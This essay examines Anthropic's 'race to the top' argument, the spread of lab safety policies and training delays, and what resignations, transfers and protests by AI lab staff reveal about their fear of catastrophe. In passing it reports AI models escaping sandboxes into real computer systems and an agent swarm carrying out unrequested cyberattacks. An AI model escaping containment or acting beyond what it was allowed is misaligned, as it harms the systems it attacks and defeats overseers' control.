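Anthropic's main argument for its own existence is the "race to the top", the idea that one company's safety practices press its rivals to match them. In the version that Amodei (2026) gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, it works roughly like this:

1. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, even if it costs money or time.
2. Some job candidates choose Anthropic because of it. Customers and journalists may start asking for it too, and the company's published risk analyses help the public and governments see what to demand.
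3. Rivals adopt the practice so that they don't lose out.

Amodei encourages this process. When candidates accept an offer because of a particular practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't much care about, and rivals will then overestimate its importance to recruits. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway.

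### Did rivals copy Anthropic?

The spread of safety frameworks is the best example. In 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. Within about a year, OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework. 80,000 Hours says that Anthropic's policy "seems to have influenced" both. The order of events and the similarity of the documents support this claim, although companies facing the same risks and governments might have written something similar anyway.

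A written policy is also easy to weaken. Carlsmith mentioned complaints that Anthropic trained a new class of models before defining the warning-sign tests it had promised, and that it loosened a security requirement. He hadn't looked into the complaints closely and thought the company's choices might have been reasonable, but he concluded that voluntary policies are a limited safeguard, especially as competition increases. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment. If rivals follow Anthropic in adopting stricter standards, they may also feel freer to relax them when Anthropic does.

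The case of embedded evaluators is harder to judge. These are outside experts who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to using them, whatever its rivals did, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic began working with them in October, and OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November.

OpenAI had reasons to act besides Anthropic's example, though its move does look like copying. The White House had called for similar steps across the industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI had also just had a serious incident of its own, in which a swarm of its AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's example may have helped persuade the government, which would still count as a race to the top, but we can't tell from the dates alone whether it did.

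Anthropic's training delay came after OpenAI had already slowed down, so it doesn't show rivals following Anthropic's lead. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) had reported in August that OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (Yicai, 2026) reported that, on the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training and testing of its strongest model in September, at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI, or each company may have been responding to its own worries.

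Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive and found a median delay of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the model probably underestimates the delay slightly.

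The two figures measure different things. Anthropic delayed one training run for six weeks, but its other research continued. Investors don't seem to have minded, since Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

Lifland thinks another of Anthropic's experiments could matter more. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. If this continued throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, according to the group's model.

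### Does Anthropic also speed up the race?

A safety-minded company that joins the race gives its rivals another competitor to beat. Amodei acknowledges this tension. He writes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading.

Mowshowitz uses that concession to argue against him. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic pushes others to race by racing to superintelligence itself, and the safety standards it spreads in return are still "woefully inadequate". If Anthropic could spread those standards without being in the lead, it has less justification for trying to lead.

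Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how far careful engineering can reduce the danger. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", in which case spreading good practice might justify some extra speed. Lifland thinks getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. No company can bring that about by setting an example to its American rivals. Amodei has moved somewhat closer to Lifland's view. In his September essay, he wrote that he had recently become convinced that investing in safety isn't enough, and that companies must also increase their models' capabilities more slowly.

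Carlsmith tried to weigh Anthropic's effect by imagining today's industry without it, and he felt worse about that world. But he noted that the comparison has to include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and many of them might be working on safety elsewhere. He is also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business. He writes that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race altogether, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

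## What resignations, new arrivals and protests from inside show

Anthropic is still in the AI race, but some of its employees have resigned. Defenders of lab staff cite such resignations as evidence that the fear is real, since people don't give up these jobs over a danger they don't believe in. Critics answer that a believer would quit, so those who stay must believe less.

### Why giving up money is evidence

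Anyone can say that AI might kill everyone, whether or not they believe it. An action is more convincing if it requires a sacrifice, because someone who is pretending has less reason to make one. Economists call this a costly signal.

Let c be what a researcher loses by quitting, mostly pay and company shares. If she sincerely fears catastrophe, quitting is worth s to her, because she stops contributing to it. If she is pretending, quitting is worth only f, the value of the attention she gets. Quitting separates sincere people from pretenders when

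f < c < s

Suppose quitting costs a researcher $1 million (c), and someone who only pretends to expect catastrophe would gain $200,000 by quitting (f). The pretender stays. A sincere researcher who values leaving at $3 million quits, and we can infer that she meant what she said. But another sincere researcher may value leaving at only $500,000, perhaps because she thinks a replacement would do the same work. She stays too, and an observer can't tell her from the pretender. So a costly resignation is good evidence that a researcher expects catastrophe, but staying is much weaker evidence that she doesn't.

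Coxon's resignation in September 2026 fits the model well, though he worked on pretraining, not safety research. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. A Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima says he is quitting the AI industry. He thinks no company can responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments step in or the whole industry slows down.

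A commentator in Fortune (2026) took the lost shares as a sign that Coxon was acting on his stated beliefs at his own expense. His post drew more than 115 million views, which would be valuable to anyone who wants a public career. But someone pretending to hold those beliefs for the attention would have waited two months, because he could probably have drawn much the same attention then and kept the shares.

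Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he might gain from damaging Anthropic, but his criticism doesn't fit that motive well. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two, as Gonzales reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (2026).

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement that OpenAI then pressed on departing staff. By his own account, he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take vested shares from anyone, which should have let him keep his. His refusal is still a strong signal, because he expected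 to lose the money at the time. He now runs the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that modelled Anthropic's training delay.

### Leaving one lab for another

Other departures are harder to interpret, often because of where the person went next. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Lichtenberg recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). He joined Anthropic, another frontier lab, the same month to continue his alignment research.

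Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021, as Huamani notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon had also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*. Critics who say that researchers quit if they expect catastrophe have to explain why so many of those who quit went straight to another lab, and why people like Carlsmith and Christiano joined from outside after years of publishing about the danger.

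Mrinank Sharma's departure is less informative about AI. He worked on safeguards at Anthropic and left in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". In his letter he blamed several crises, including AI, and he left to study poetry. He gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the industry, but we can't tell how much fear of AI contributed to his decision.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October, was mainly worried about how the company works. He had led transparency work on its safety team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), and had written the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI improves its guardrails by trial and error, which "guarantees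 periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems get more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could make the same complaint, so Robinson's resignation is better evidence about OpenAI's culture than about his p(doom). The coverage doesn't report what he gave up or where he was going.

### Google DeepMind

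Less is on record about Google DeepMind. Two members of its safety staff spoke publicly in September, days after Coxon. Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer who worked on alignment, had left in July. "I earnestly believe that AI has the potential to kill us all," he wrote in a post quoted in The News International's *Former Google DeepMind researcher warns autonomous AI could wipe out humanity* (2026). He said that in his next job he would help more people work on reducing catastrophic risk.

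Josh Engels had left DeepMind a few weeks before he spoke out, and went to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that Engels had enjoyed his work at DeepMind and turned down offers from both Anthropic and OpenAI. He thinks there is a real chance, though hard to quantify, that AI will cause serious harm within five years. Turning down those offers probably cost him a lot of money, but unlike Coxon, neither man is known to have given up unvested shares. Axios points out that researchers who had earlier resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. Quitting would then have cost them less money, which makes it a weaker signal of how worried they were.

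Several other Google employees said publicly that they resigned over a different issue, the company's April 2026 agreement to let the Pentagon use its AI, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who objected to military uses of AI, explains in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that he could no longer stay in good conscience once he saw how weak the contract's restrictions were. His resignation shows that lab staff do sometimes give up their jobs on principle, but it doesn't show how likely he thinks extinction is.

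Many people leave for ordinary reasons. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, left DeepMind for OpenAI in June. A single departure can also have two explanations. Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left in August to found a startup with three colleagues, and an update to Turner's essay says that he was "honoring his pledge". Both explanations may be true, but an outsider couldn't have inferred either from the departure alone.

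### Do the people who stay believe less?

Critics are right that if the most worried people are more likely to leave, or never apply, those who remain will be less worried on average than they would otherwise have been. We can estimate how large this selection effect might be.

In a hypothetical team of 100 people, half put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and half at 5%, so the average is 15%. Over a year, ten of the very worried people leave and two of the others do. That leaves 40 people at 25% and 48 at 5%, and the average falls to about 14%. The very worried were five times as likely to leave, yet they still make up 45% of the team. For the average to fall to 6%, all but two or three of them would have to leave.

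That could happen in a small team. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had dropped from about 30 to about 16. If half of the 30 had put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and half at 5%, and all 14 leavers had come from the more worried half, the average estimate would have fallen from 15% to about 6%. This is the most extreme case, and nobody has published the leavers' estimates, but departures on this scale could change a team's average a lot. They can also make another lab's staff more worried on average, as Leike's move to Anthropic did.

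Comparable counts for Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't seem to be public, and raw counts would need careful interpretation. Robinson described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after only three and a half years, but that could reflect rapid hiring rather than resignations. Some departures are also involuntary. Bot Mutiny cites reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

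If the critics were right that the most worried people always leave, we would also expect senior staff to be the calmest, because they've had the most time to leave. Marks's impression is that they are the most concerned, though they may have learned frightening things after they joined.

We can't tell from any of this what a particular employee thinks. Someone picked at random from the imaginary team after the departures still has a 45% chance of being very worried. If she has said publicly that she is, and given reasons, her statement should count for far more than the team's average.

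*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints Coxon's resignation post, which discusses why people who fear AI keep building it. His account is useful because he has no obvious reason to flatter the colleagues he left. Coxon thinks people at Anthropic understand the stakes better than people at OpenAI, but carry on because "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He adds that executives and senior researchers at the labs soften their language for the press and express fear in private.

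His account gives some support to what the critics say about OpenAI, but almost none to what they say about Anthropic. He thinks his former colleagues at Anthropic are showing bad judgement by making a "hubristic gamble". The Next Web similarly contrasts Coxon with Hubinger, saying that both know the argument for staying in the race but only Hubinger finds it good enough to keep working on that basis.

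### Staying and speaking out

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). He warned that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about an organisation's failings are often the first to leave. A worried researcher might therefore stay because she thinks nobody would be there to object if everyone like her left.

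People often protest internally before they quit. Turner describes in Transformer how he used an internal channel to challenge a claim by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that the company's principles had not changed. Many colleagues also expressed disappointment. He quit only after the protests had failed. Others think they need to leave before they can speak openly. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the risks.

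The largest protest from inside the labs so far is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published in July 2026 after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed testing environment. The signers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Lichtenberg reports more than 1,100 signers, all employees of frontier AI companies, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports more than 1,300.

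A signature on this letter is weak evidence that the signer expects catastrophe. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed it, so an ordinary employee risked little by signing. Signing also didn't commit anyone to a probability, and someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could still want the industry to be able to slow down. Hubinger and Marks took a bigger risk when they publicly backed a colleague who had just denounced their employer.

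The names of the signatories are more informative than their number. Coxon and Amodei both signed, but within two months Coxon had quit, while Amodei was still running Anthropic. Both thought the industry needs a way to slow down, but they disagreed about whether to keep working in it until it has one. Before September, a critic could have argued that Coxon must not really expect catastrophe, because Coxon still worked in the industry.

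Some people who haven't put their names to anything also seem concerned. Coxon said that many of his colleagues in the industry now use words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the path toward self-improving models, according to the Wall Street Journal report in To Vima. They had new reasons to worry over the summer, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and into real computer systems, and both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, Huamani reports. Insiders who want a slowdown disagree about how far it should go. Pachocki favours voluntary steps and binding rules for all AI companies, Nolan writes, while Coxon thinks that preventing a global race may take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

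Someone can talk about an endgame without putting a high probability on extinction, and "many" is Coxon's own impression of his colleagues. But if he is right, it's harder to argue that staff who stay must be comfortable with what they are building.

### The shares of those who stay

A researcher who stays keeps her shares, which create a conflict of interest. Suppose she has $5 million in company stock and has to advise on whether to delay a model. If the delay would cut the company's value by a tenth, it would cost her $500,000.

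When Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, one reader asked why he felt comfortable accepting shares. The reader thought that people who evaluate an AI system should first make sure they won't lose a fortune if they find it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest is real. He said it could distort his judgement, and that even if it didn't, what is best for a shareholder might not be best for the world. The conflict would be most serious for a decision such as whether to drop out of the AI race.

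He decided to accept the shares anyway, at least for now. He could give some of the money away, but he also wanted security, freedom to choose later jobs, and the means to help his family. He also argued that if only safety staff were asked to refuse shares, the large pay cut might lead strong researchers who care about both safety and money to choose capabilities jobs instead.

An Anthropic employee who holds shares replied that the shares make little difference to their decisions. The employee couldn't recall ever thinking about them when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. They admitted to other sources of bias, such as their social circle, a secure high-status job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge. Another reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about the money is poor evidence that it has no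 effect. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to be sceptical.

Giving the money away doesn't entirely solve this. Another Anthropic employee said they had made a legally binding pledge to give half their shares to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. That removes much of the selfish motive, but a donor still wants the shares to be worth more, and may find it easier to excuse a risky decision if the proceeds will pay for something good.

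The conflict of interest is a reason to distrust lab staff when they say that a model is safe enough or that their company should keep competing, but it's not a good reason to think they are lying when they say the danger is high. An employee who says her company's product might kill everyone is speaking against her own financial interest, unless such warnings raise the share price. She may sincerely believe her estimate of a 10% risk, but without the shares she might have said 20%, or told her employer to stop.
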